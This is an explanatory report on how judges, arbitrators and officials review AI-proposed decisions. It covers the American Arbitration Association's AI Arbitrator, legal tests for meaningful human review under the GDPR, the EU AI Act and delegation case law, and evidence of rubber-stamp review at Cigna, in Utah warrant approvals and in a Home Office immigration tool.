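# Human review of AI-proposed decisions in courts, tribunals and benefits agencies

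## What a reviewer of an AI-proposed decision does

Arbitration bodies, courts and benefits agencies have begun to use AI systems to suggest how legal cases should be decided. A judge, arbitrator or official reviews each suggestion and approves, changes or rejects it before it takes effect. The arrangement depends on the reviewer noticing when a suggestion is wrong.

Adjudication means deciding a person's rights or claims by applying rules to evidence. For example, a woman quits a warehouse job after her employer halves her hours, the state refuses her unemployment benefits, and she appeals. The record is everything the decision must rest on: the refusal letter, the employer's statement, her pay slips and her testimony. The decision-maker draws findings from the record, which are the conclusions of fact or law that the outcome depends on. One finding is that she quit and was not fired, and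 another is that the cut in hours gave her good cause to leave. If an AI system has read the file first and suggests refusing the benefits, that suggestion is the proposed outcome, with or without drafted reasons. The reviewer is the official who must approve, change or reject it. Nevada's unemployment agency has turned to AI for draft rulings in appeals of this kind, but the fullest public description of such a workflow by its operator comes from private arbitration.

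### One case through the AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, two parties agree to have a private decision-maker, instead of a court, settle their dispute. The decision, called an award, usually binds them. The American Arbitration Association, a large US arbitration provider, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. The association built it with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to *International Arbitration*, from the law firm Akin.

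Suppose a subcontractor claims a builder owes it $60,000 for drywall, and the builder says the work was defective. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files a short account of the dispute and the sum it wants online, and pays a $2,500 fee that covers administration and the human arbitrator's pay. The builder has ten business days to agree to the process. If it declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. If it agrees, both sides have consented to let the AI make "a preliminary decision" that a human arbitrator will review, revise as needed and finalize. The association's public FAQ describes the tool less directly, as an aid to analysis and summary.

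The subcontractor then files its statement, exhibits and legal authority, the builder answers, and the subcontractor replies, with ten business days for each step. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only these submissions. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page explains that the system summarizes the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or edit the result. The system then produces a case summary, a timeline and a list of key issues, on which the parties can comment for the arbitrator. If the summary misstates the builder's complaint about bad work as one about late work, the builder can object at this stage. The parties' corrections can also restore something the system left out. The launch announcement, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, calls the parties "the first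 level of human oversight".

The AI Arbitrator also picks the human who will check its work, choosing from the American Arbitration Association's roster of arbitrators. Either party can object on grounds such as bias, and under the association's rules an objection is enough for the AI to select a replacement.

From here on, the parties see nothing until the end. The AI summarizes the key issues, such as whether the drywall met the contract's specification and what the repair cost, and the arbitrator edits the summaries. The AI then writes an analysis of each issue, and the arbitrator gives feedback. After that, the AI drafts an award with brief reasoning, any damages, and the split of fees and costs. The draft cites the record, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part, and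 signs the award. Dechert, a law firm, describes the arbitrator as directing the tool to produce the analysis and the draft, which is a fair reading of the sequence. "Review" is therefore a slightly imprecise word, because the arbitrator has already shaped what went into the draft award and is partly checking their own work.

If both sides use the full ten business days at each step, filing through the last reply takes eight weeks, and each party may ask for five more business days in each submission period. The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, so an arbitrator who waits for that feedback has about one working week to review the issues and the draft and sign the award. After that, a party has ten business days to ask for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator may not reopen the merits. Bloomberg Government's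 *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, as saying that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. Any mistake about the drywall that the arbitrator misses will therefore probably stand.

Software faults can also interfere with review. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 list a repaired defect that had let arbitrators move on to the award amounts before completing the required feedback on key issues, and another that had let the award step use an unfinished issue analysis. Four faults were still open then. One sends duplicate emails, but the other three affect what the arbitrator reads: the analysis of a key issue may not appear, the case summary may be missing from the overview page, and that page may wrongly indicate that the claimant filed no position statement.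 An arbitrator who trusted the overview page could then decide the case without considering the claimant's main argument. The association asks users who encounter any of these three faults to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything.

As of December 2026, the AI Arbitrator handles two-party, documents-only disputes in construction and, more recently, general commercial matters. The July notes limit it to claims for money and exclude binding arbitration in California. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* describes cases with several parties, large sums or live witnesses as unsuitable.

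Little is known about the tool's results. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the tool had not produced a single award by March 2026, partly because both sides must opt in. In December 2026, the association's page on the tool gave no caseload but advertised cost savings of 35–45% and resolution 20–25% faster. These are the association's own figures. The 20–25% figure had already appeared in October 2025, before the launch, attributed to "early testing", so it could not have come from finished live cases at that point. The association has also told reporters that a case can take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50% that does not match the 20–25% figure. Akin treats the shorter timetable as a projection. None of these figures measures accuracy, and the page does not disclose how often the drafts are wrong or how often arbitrators change them.

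### A draft, a set of recommendations or a score

The AI Arbitrator gives its reviewer a full draft decision. Other systems provide less, and the reviewer's task depends on how much they provide.

A full draft presents the facts, law and conclusion together in finished prose. To check it, the reviewer has to pick out each finding, locate the evidence for it, and ask whether the conclusion follows. In the warehouse worker's appeal, the referee (the official who hears such appeals) can catch a misquoted pay slip by opening the exhibit. Omissions are harder to catch, because a ruling that never mentions the pay slips reads as smoothly as one that weighs them, and nothing in the draft prompts the referee to look for what is missing. Disagreeing with the draft also takes work, because changing one finding may mean rewriting the reasons that depend on it.

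A system can instead give a recommendation on each legal requirement. For the same appeal, it might suggest that the claimant quit, that she lacked good cause, and that she is available for new work. The referee can accept the recommendations on quitting and availability, reject the one on good cause, and see at once how the rejection affects the outcome. Each question is narrow enough to check against the record. The weak point is now the list of requirements, which may be incomplete. If the law has an exception for workers whose employer changes the terms of the job and the list omits it, a referee who answers every listed question correctly can still reach the wrong result. The referee also has to write the reasons or have them drafted afterward.

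A risk score is a number, such as a 70% chance that a claim is improper, with no findings or references to exhibits. The referee can check whether the system used the right inputs, such as the claimant's wages and dates of employment, and whether the score is relevant to the legal question. Little else can be checked against the record, because the score describes how often similar claims turn out to be improper. The 70% is not wrong if her claim proves sound, since three in ten such claims should be sound. The scores' accuracy can be judged only over many cases. The referee still has to decide the whole case without help, while seeing a score that points toward one outcome.

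The AI Arbitrator combines the first two forms, since the human arbitrator works through analyses issue by issue before seeing the draft award. The repaired defect in the July notes was therefore more serious than it sounds, because it let an arbitrator skip the feedback on the issues and, in effect, check only the finished draft.

### What the review is for

Institutions give several reasons for keeping a person in the process, often in the same paragraph, and a review can satisfy one but not another.

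One reason for human review is to catch errors. The American Arbitration Association makes the human arbitrator "ultimately responsible for detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before the award issues, but it is unclear whether arbitrators will do so. In the association's *The AI Arbitrator*, an opinion piece from May 2026, the writer acknowledges the prediction that they will rubber-stamp the drafts but prefers to believe they will be "extra vigilant". That hope is reasonable for the first few cases, when everybody is watching. In Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks how arbitrators can police the output and still save time. Reading the whole file afresh would catch the most errors, but it would also use up much of the time the tool is meant to save.

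A reviewer may also supply judgment. Some questions have no answer in the file, such as how much a hasty repair should count against a builder who had a deadline to meet. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* argues that a good arbitrator weighs competing arguments as well as processing information, and that AI lacks "lived legal judgment". An arbitrator might think hard and well about what is fair between the parties while relying on a false summary of an exhibit.

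A third purpose of review is to make someone responsible for the award. Whoever signs it takes on that responsibility, whether they spent two days on the file or two minutes. Under the American Arbitration Association rules, the parties agree not to hold the association or the arbitrator liable for any act or omission connected with the case, and not to call the arbitrator to testify about it. A party harmed by a careless review therefore cannot collect damages for it. The arbitrator is still answerable as the award's named author, with a professional reputation and a place on the roster to protect.

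Finally, review reassures the parties. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* describes showing users how the system interpreted their submissions, so that they need not wonder whether it understood them. Review can reassure people well before there is any evidence that it works. Mike Pipkin, a construction arbitrator who tested the tool during 2025, described his own change of mind in *From Skeptic to Steward* in February 2026. He wrote that the human role "provides confidence" that experienced arbitrators still oversee the disputes. At that date, no arbitrator had yet reviewed a draft award in a live case and issued it. Review may also correct many mistakes without reassuring anyone, as when an agency re-examines a sample of its rulings and claimants never hear of it.

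A signature can show that a review served each of these purposes except catching errors. Symbolic review, which exists on paper but has little chance of changing a wrong outcome, can still assign responsibility and reassure the parties.

### Terms for errors and for reviewers

Judging whether a review catches errors requires a few more terms for mistakes in the draft and for what the reviewer does with it. The examples involve unemployment appeals like the warehouse worker's, and the numbers are invented.

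| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Error of commission | A mistake visible in the draft | The draft quotes her as saying she "wanted a change", words that appear nowhere in her testimony |
| Error of omission | Something the draft should contain and does not | The draft never mentions the pay slips that show her hours cut in half |
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking | The referee leaves the pay slips unopened because the draft looks complete |
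| Over-reliance | Accepting AI output that is wrong | The referee signs a refusal although she had good cause to quit |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI output that is right | The draft correctly grants benefits, and a referee who distrusts software refuses them |
| Catch rate | The share of wrong proposals that the reviewer corrects | Of 100 wrong drafts, the referee puts 40 right: 40% |
| Wrongful-change rate | The share of right proposals that the reviewer makes wrong | Of 900 right drafts, the referee spoils 18: 2% |
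| Override rate | The share of all proposals that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly | The referee changes 58 of 1,000 drafts: 5.8% |

Over-reliance happens in a particular case and does not require automation bias, which is a habit of mind. For example, a referee without that habit will still over-rely on the AI's proposal if the agency allows six minutes for a file that needs an hour.

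The catch rate means little without the wrongful-change rate. In the table's example, 100 of 1,000 drafts were wrong before review. The referee corrected 40 of those but added 18 new mistakes, so review reduced the number of wrong rulings to 78. Now suppose the system improves until only 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, and the referee's two rates stay the same. The referee corrects 8 drafts and introduces mistakes into about 20 others, leaving roughly 32 wrong rulings, compared with 20 without review. In general, if a share *e* of the proposals is wrong, the catch rate is *c* and the wrongful-change rate is *w*, review lowers the number of wrong outcomes only when *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *w*. This referee breaks even when a little under 5% of the drafts are wrong. The calculation counts all mistakes equally, although wrongly refusing someone a month's income is worse than most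 clerical slips. A referee's rates may well also shift as the drafts get better.

The override rate is the easiest of the three rates to collect, because an agency can get it from its case system without knowing which drafts were right. For the same reason, it is a weak measure of quality. A referee who changed 58 drafts at random would have the same 5.8% override rate as the referee in the table, but would correct at most about six wrong rulings and spoil about 52 good ones.

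## What the law counts as real human review

A referee who signs the warehouse worker's draft refusal without opening her pay slips has reviewed it in name only. Whether that counts as review in law depends on the country and the kind of body deciding the case, because no single statute covers human review of proposed outcomes. Data protection law, the European Union's AI Act and much older rules about who may decide a case each cover part of it, and court policies add further conditions.

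Together, these sources support a working test with five elements. The reviewer must have the authority to change the result, the competence to judge it, access to the relevant material and enough time, and must actually consider the case. European regulators spelled out authority, competence and access years ago. The time requirement has the least support in the texts. None of these laws sets a minimum, so a court would have to infer one from the duty to consider the case, because considering a file takes at least as long as reading it.

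All five elements concern the conditions of the review and the reviewer's conduct. A reviewer can satisfy all five and still miss many of the AI's errors, which only separate testing would reveal.

### When a signature leaves the decision automated

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as being refused unemployment benefits. Article 22 allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes them with suitable safeguards.

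Adding a human reviewer frees an agency from the restriction only if the reviewer actually influences the decision. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, European data protection regulators warned that an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an official routinely applies the machine's output and has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For the review to count, the official needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not bind courts. British guidance uses much the same wording.

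The EU Court of Justice widened the restriction on automated decisions in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay debts, and a lender had refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision.

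The same reasoning could apply to benefits. If an agency in an EU country refuses nearly every claim that a contractor's system scores above a 60% risk of being improper, the score could be the decision in law, even though an official signs each refusal. The ruling leaves open how heavily the official can rely on the score before this happens. A high rate of agreement with the score is not enough to tell, because an official who checks every file thoroughly will also agree with an accurate system most of the time. The agency would need to show what else the official relied on.

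In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what Uber's reviewers actually did. Uber had blocked drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud, and argued that employees on its risk team had investigated each case. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that the employees' part amounted to little more than a symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before blocking them. In a companion ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied Article 22 to automated deductions from drivers' pay. The Uber ruling is more useful for anyone setting up a review, because the court was not satisfied with a description of the procedure and required evidence about the particular people who did the reviewing.

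The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. The Act is looser than the EU rule because it generally lets organizations automate decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, provided they inform the person, let them make representations and contest the result, and offer human intervention. Ministers can further define meaningful involvement by regulation.

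The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, set out its expectations in AI guidance that predates the Act. Reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all available input data and any other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. "Weigh and interpret" is the closest any of these texts comes to describing actual consideration.

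Data protection law constrains agencies more than courts. Under the GDPR, regulators cannot supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a litigant who suspects that a judge signed a draft without reading it would usually have to raise this on appeal.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and systems used similarly in arbitration. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are also included. A tool that performs only a narrow or preparatory task may be exempt from the classification. A program that builds chronologies could plausibly qualify for that exemption, but one that drafts rulings probably would not.

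These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court and benefits systems, so Article 14 does not yet bind any court or agency.

Once the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The deployer (the court or agency that uses the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. This duty of support is the closest the Act comes to requiring that overseers be given time for review.

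The Act also requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and note that the Act mentions no other. The drafting history does little to explain the choice. The European Parliament had cited experiments and called for safety by design and proper training to overcome the bias, but the final recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles) omit that discussion.

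Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, while the bias arises at the deployer, where caseloads, targets and office habits shape how people work. A vendor might satisfy the wording by putting a warning on every screen, which would do very little for a referee whose agency allows too few minutes per file. They also expect enforcement to be difficult, because proving that automation bias affected a decision requires some idea of what the unbiased decision would have been, and many legal questions have no agreed right answer. They propose that the technical standards now being written under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for the result.

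A court that deploys such a system must also decide who will oversee it. Judges are the obvious candidates because they have legal training, they already have to give reasons, and their independence leaves them freer than most officials to reject a proposed outcome. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, weighed judges' skills, motivations and biases against the Act's requirements and concluded that the task is too big for judges who review each output on their own. Banks proposes a different way to involve them in oversight.

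The conclusion seems right for faults that appear only across many cases. Suppose a system undervalues testimony from claimants who have no lawyer. Each draft might look defensible, and a judge with forty such files a year would have little chance of noticing the pattern. Legal training also does not teach how language models fail. Somebody with access to all the cases has to look for these faults. But only the judge is in a position to review an individual case, because nobody else has both read the file and has the power to decide it. A court could therefore make its judges responsible for each ruling and a separate team responsible for the system. It would have to do so carefully, because a team that tracks how often each judge departs from the AI's proposals could itself threaten judicial independence.

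### The rule against delegating judgment

Judges and officials have always had help from staff who research the law, summarize evidence and write drafts. The law has allowed this as long as the person with the power to decide makes the decision, and courts worked out the limits on such help long before AI could provide it.

The classic American statement of what a decision-maker must do comes from *Morgan v. United States*, a 1936 Supreme Court ruling. The Secretary of Agriculture had capped the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents complained that he had never heard or read the evidence. The Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could hold the hearing and sift and analyze the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it.

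The warehouse worker could find it hard to prove a breach of this protection. When the same dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court held that the Secretary should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision. Later rulings let parties question an official about this mainly where there is strong evidence of bad faith. An American claimant may therefore have a right to a referee who considers the evidence, but no practical way to ask whether the referee did so. Any proof would have to come from the documents and computer logs that the review leaves behind.

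South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal dealt with a closer parallel to AI drafting in a case that began in 1999. Dario Milo, now a partner at a law firm, was the arbitrator's assistant and describes the case in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026). The arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, explained his views of a commercial dispute to Milo and told him how to craft the award. Milo wrote a first draft, which Reynolds restructured and substantively edited. The losing company learned of this from the fee statement and asked the courts to set the award aside, arguing that Reynolds had delegated his decision.

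The company lost. The court found that the parties had agreed to substantive help from an assistant, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. But the assistant could not take over the decision. The test was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

Reynolds had formed a view before Milo began to write, which matters when applying the ruling to AI. A judge who decides that the worker had good cause to quit, and then has an AI system draft the reasons, is in much the same position as Reynolds, unlike a judge who first learns from the draft what the outcome might be. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator falls between the two, because the arbitrator gives feedback on the AI's issue analyses before seeing a draft award. The parties have at least consented, which was half of the reason Reynolds's award survived.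 Whether the other half applies depends on what the individual arbitrator does with those analyses.

The same question arose again in South Africa in the High Court case *FJL v TGO* (2026). A divorced father wanted to move two children out of their private school, and an acting judge ordered that they stay there while he pursued an appeal. The ruling contained wrong citations, misattributed quotations and a case that does not exist. On 31 July 2026, three judges upheld the order. Two of them considered it correct on the merits and expressly declined to discuss AI.

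The third, Judge Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the outcome but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case. She did not find that AI had also produced the reasoning, but City Lawyer quotes her as saying that if "the true decision maker was a machine", this would have infringed the father's rights under section 34 of the constitution. That section guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent and impartial tribunal. In her view, handing the decision to a machine would also have breached the acting judge's oath of office. She sent her judgment to the body that regulates lawyers so that it could investigate.

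Milo calls this the leading judicial discussion in the common law world of judges delegating decisions to AI. It may be, but it is one judge's account of how she would have ruled on facts she did not find. It also leaves the remedy open, because both sides had accepted that the acting judge's order was valid whatever he had done, so nobody argued that an order decided by a machine would be void.

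The case also shows that invented citations are evidence of poor checking but do little to prove that a judge delegated the decision to AI. The acting judge may have weighed the children's interests with care and used AI only to find authorities, while another judge could let a system decide everything and sign a ruling with flawless citations. The Quebec Superior Court was apparently readier to infer delegation from invented citations. Milo mentions reports from April 2026 that it had set aside an arbitrator's award because his use of AI, revealed by hallucinated authorities, effectively meant that the tool had decided.

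### Court policies on AI drafting

Most court policies accept the rule against delegating judgment. They disagree about whether a draft ruling already breaks it.

New York is among the more permissive jurisdictions. Its interim AI policy binds every judge and court employee in the state system. The court system's advisory committee on AI concludes from the policy and the rules on judicial conduct that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. The policy limits this permission by deeming general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research, so a judge who wants an AI draft has to use a more specialized tool. The court system approves tools only as technologically safe to use, and the judge has to decide whether a tool is suitable for the task.

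Williams (2026), who works in the New York courts, criticizes this arrangement in *From Process to Evidence*. Bar associations and courts in the state keep calling for error rates and independent tests of legal AI. Since almost none exist, they prescribe training, checklists and careful review. Williams also argues that reviewing a draft cannot reveal errors of omission, even in principle, because the only way to find a missing precedent is to redo the research. That goes a little too far, since the opposing party will often point out what is missing, but it is a fair objection to any policy that only tells reviewers to "verify the output".

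England and Wales set a stricter standard in October 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not replace it. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's requirement that the judge in charge of a case review, verify and approve anything an AI tool produces for it. The judge remains fully accountable and may use only approved tools, with web access disabled.

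The English pilots so far have covered summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work, but not proposed outcomes. Whether a judge could lawfully start from a draft ruling depends on what "displacing" means. The statement reserves weighing witnesses' evidence for judges, so if a draft already does this, a judge's later approval might not cure the problem. The pilots also examined how much human checking the tools need, which is more than most court systems have attempted.

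An article from the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that 17% of American state courts use generative AI and 70% prohibit employees from using AI tools for court business. The article also reproduces a risk scale from the National Center for State Courts. The scale rates drafting opinions as "moderate" risk, which means a person should actively verify accuracy. It rates sentencing recommendations as "high" risk, which means a person must review the output and make the final decision. The moderate rating is hard to defend if the draft opinion also proposes who wins, because a draft that ends in an eviction affects someone's rights about as much as a sentencing recommendation does.

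California's Senate Bill 574 does not bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). It can be misread because its title mentions judicial officers and the R Street Institute described the version that the state Senate passed in January as including such a bar. An earlier version would have made judges disclose whether they, or anyone helping them, had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling, but legislators removed that duty, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use*.

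SB 574 requires the Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, to publicly revisit Standard 10.80, its guidelines on judges' use of generative AI in deciding cases. According to ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says*, the guidelines suggest that judges consider disclosing when they use AI to create content for the public. A California judge who starts from an AI draft in January 2027 will therefore not break any rule in the law.

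Under California's SB 574, an arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* discussed an earlier draft of the bill and concluded that the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator could not be used in California cases if the bill passed as written. The final law kept the ban on delegation, and the association already excludes binding arbitration in California from the tool.

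The wording is still ambiguous. If the first weighing of the evidence is a "part" of the decision, an arbitrator who lets the AI do it breaks the law even if they check the result carefully. On a narrower reading, an arbitrator who works through every issue and reaches their own view has delegated nothing. The legislature did envisage some use of AI, since the disclosure rule would otherwise have no purpose. But the section has no exception for parties who consent, so the agreement that helped save Reynolds's award in South Africa might not save one in California.

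### Turning the legal test into audit questions

An auditor cannot observe whether a reviewer exercised judgment, and asking the reviewer will not help much because almost everyone will say yes. The Uber ruling suggests looking for evidence about particular people and particular cases. Much of this evidence exists only if the agency or court decided to keep it before the first draft went out. Logs are better at ruling out real review than at proving it. If they show that nobody opened the pay slips in any form, then nobody considered them, but a referee can also open an exhibit without reading it.

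The questions below come from all the legal sources combined, and no single institution has to satisfy every one. For example, the row on strong reliance applies where the GDPR does, and the row on the parties' knowledge applies mainly to arbitration.

| Legal element | Main source | Question for the auditor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | EU data protection guidelines; AI Act | Can reviewers change an outcome without a supervisor's permission, and have their changes stood? | System permissions; a list of changed drafts and what happened to each |
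| Competence | The same; the Uber ruling | Did each person who signed have the required legal qualifications and training in this tool's known faults? | Qualifications and training dates, matched to signatures |
| Access to the material | EU and UK data protection guidance | Could the reviewer open the whole record, including exhibits that the draft never cites? | A test login; access logs |
| Time | Inferred from the duty to consider | Was there enough time between opening and signing the file to read it? | Timestamps, page counts, daily case targets |
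| Actual consideration | *Morgan*; UK guidance | Did the reviewer open the exhibits that decided the case, and do the reasons answer the losing party's main argument? | Viewing logs, the parties' submissions, the signed decision |
| Own judgment | The ruling on Reynolds's award; *FJL v TGO*; SB 574 for arbitrators | Is there any trace of the reviewer's own view on the disputed issues? | Notes, instructions to the AI, successive versions of the draft |
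| No strong reliance on a score | SCHUFA | When the system points to refusal, how often does refusal follow, and what else do the reasons rest on? | Scores matched to outcomes; a sample of reasons |
| Awareness of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14 | Do the provider's instructions explain how users over-rely on this tool, and have reviewers received them? | Manuals, training materials, attendance records |
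| The parties' knowledge | The ruling on Reynolds's award; SB 574 | Did the parties know beforehand what the AI would do, and could they comment on anything it brought in from outside the record? | Dated notices, consent forms, the parties' comments |

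## How review turns into a formality

A reviewer can have the authority, competence and access the law requires and still approve nearly everything without reading it. Part of the explanation is automation bias, which researchers first noticed in airline cockpits. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, cite a 2012 review of 74 papers that found the effect across many fields, but they describe later experiments in which it did not appear. They conclude that whether an official working with a machine shows automation bias depends partly on the conditions of the work.

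An agency can create several of those conditions with a staffing decision or a drop-down menu, and they have little to do with psychology. They were making reviews a formality long before AI systems could draft rulings.

### Too little time for the file

Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, signed such refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. A program called PXDX compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay, and flagged the mismatches. According to company records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

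One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At one minute per claim, that would have taken about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. The same doctor refused to approve payment for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician. He appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent doctor overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, so the company would have learned about few of its mistakes.

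Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that doctors refused claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two members later sued in federal court in California, arguing, according to The Hospitalist, that Cigna broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review.

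The shortage of time was deliberate. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared. Anyone who can obtain records like these and the length of a typical file can work out whether a reviewer had time to read the files.

Reviews can also be very short when a person wrote the proposal. Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an online system, and a judge reads the officer's sworn statement and decides whether it shows probable cause. The system logs when the judge opens each application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), an article in the Harvard Law Review, uses these logs to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and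 one approval in ten took less than a minute. Judges approved over 93% of applications on the first attempt and over 98% eventually.

The median approved application was 979 words long, and the median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds. To read that many words in that time, a judge would have to spend all of it reading, at about 345 words a minute. Adults average 238 when reading nonfiction. Judges probably read faster than most people, and some of the text is boilerplate. Even so, the article estimates that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or did not read them in full. The researchers also read a random sample and found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague or contained important errors.

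The Utah Judiciary disagrees with the researchers' conclusions. It told them about inaccuracies in their data almost a year before publication, and its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). That average is compatible with the researchers' median of three minutes, because a few very long reviews pull the average far above the median. The researchers' own average was nearly 23 minutes, or about 9 once they removed 17 extreme cases.

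The data may have a flaw. Some judges said the software had ended their session in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this but concede that their version of the data would probably not have revealed it.

The most useful result for an outsider is that approval times in Utah had almost no correlation with the word count of the application (0.069), although length did matter somewhat in an analysis that controlled for other factors. A judge who reads every page should take longer over a long application than a short one. A court that logs opening and signing times could make the same comparison for AI drafts in an afternoon.

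Quick warrant review probably predates electronic filing. *Unwarranted Warrants?* cites a 1985 observational study of 84 warrant proceedings, in which the median time was 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

### Disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Utah's judges took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds to deny a warrant, more than twice as long as to approve one. In theory a denial should be quicker, because a judge can refuse once one required element is missing but must find all of them to approve. The denied applications may have been longer or harder, but the state did not keep their text, so the researchers could not check. The pattern also fits a judge who expects to approve and slows down only when something looks wrong.

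The UK Home Office has built a similar imbalance into its immigration software. Its Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, applies fixed rules rather than machine learning to immigration records and recommends an enforcement step, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International (2025) described the process in a complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, drawing on training materials released under freedom of information law.

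Privacy International's earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, says that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. In removal cases, the explanation can be just a reason picked from a menu, with a written explanation optional. A caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update other Home Office databases so that the same recommendation does not come back. Accepting requires no reason. The caseworker then has 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 days to change an acceptance.

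None of this is much work in a single case, but it adds up over a day of fifty cases, and a caseworker with a backlog and a target will notice the extra work.

The Home Office has a reasonable purpose for collecting the reasons, since they help staff find faults in the rules and the data. It says it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and points out that accepting one has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. That weakens the complaint a little, because accepting also takes some paperwork. Privacy International has documented the imbalance but not its effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing rejection rates under the current design with rates under one that treats both choices alike.

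In a freedom of information decision in November 2024, the ICO accepted that IPIC only makes recommendations. The decision did not cover how well caseworkers check those recommendations. Privacy International raised that issue directly in its August 2025 complaint.

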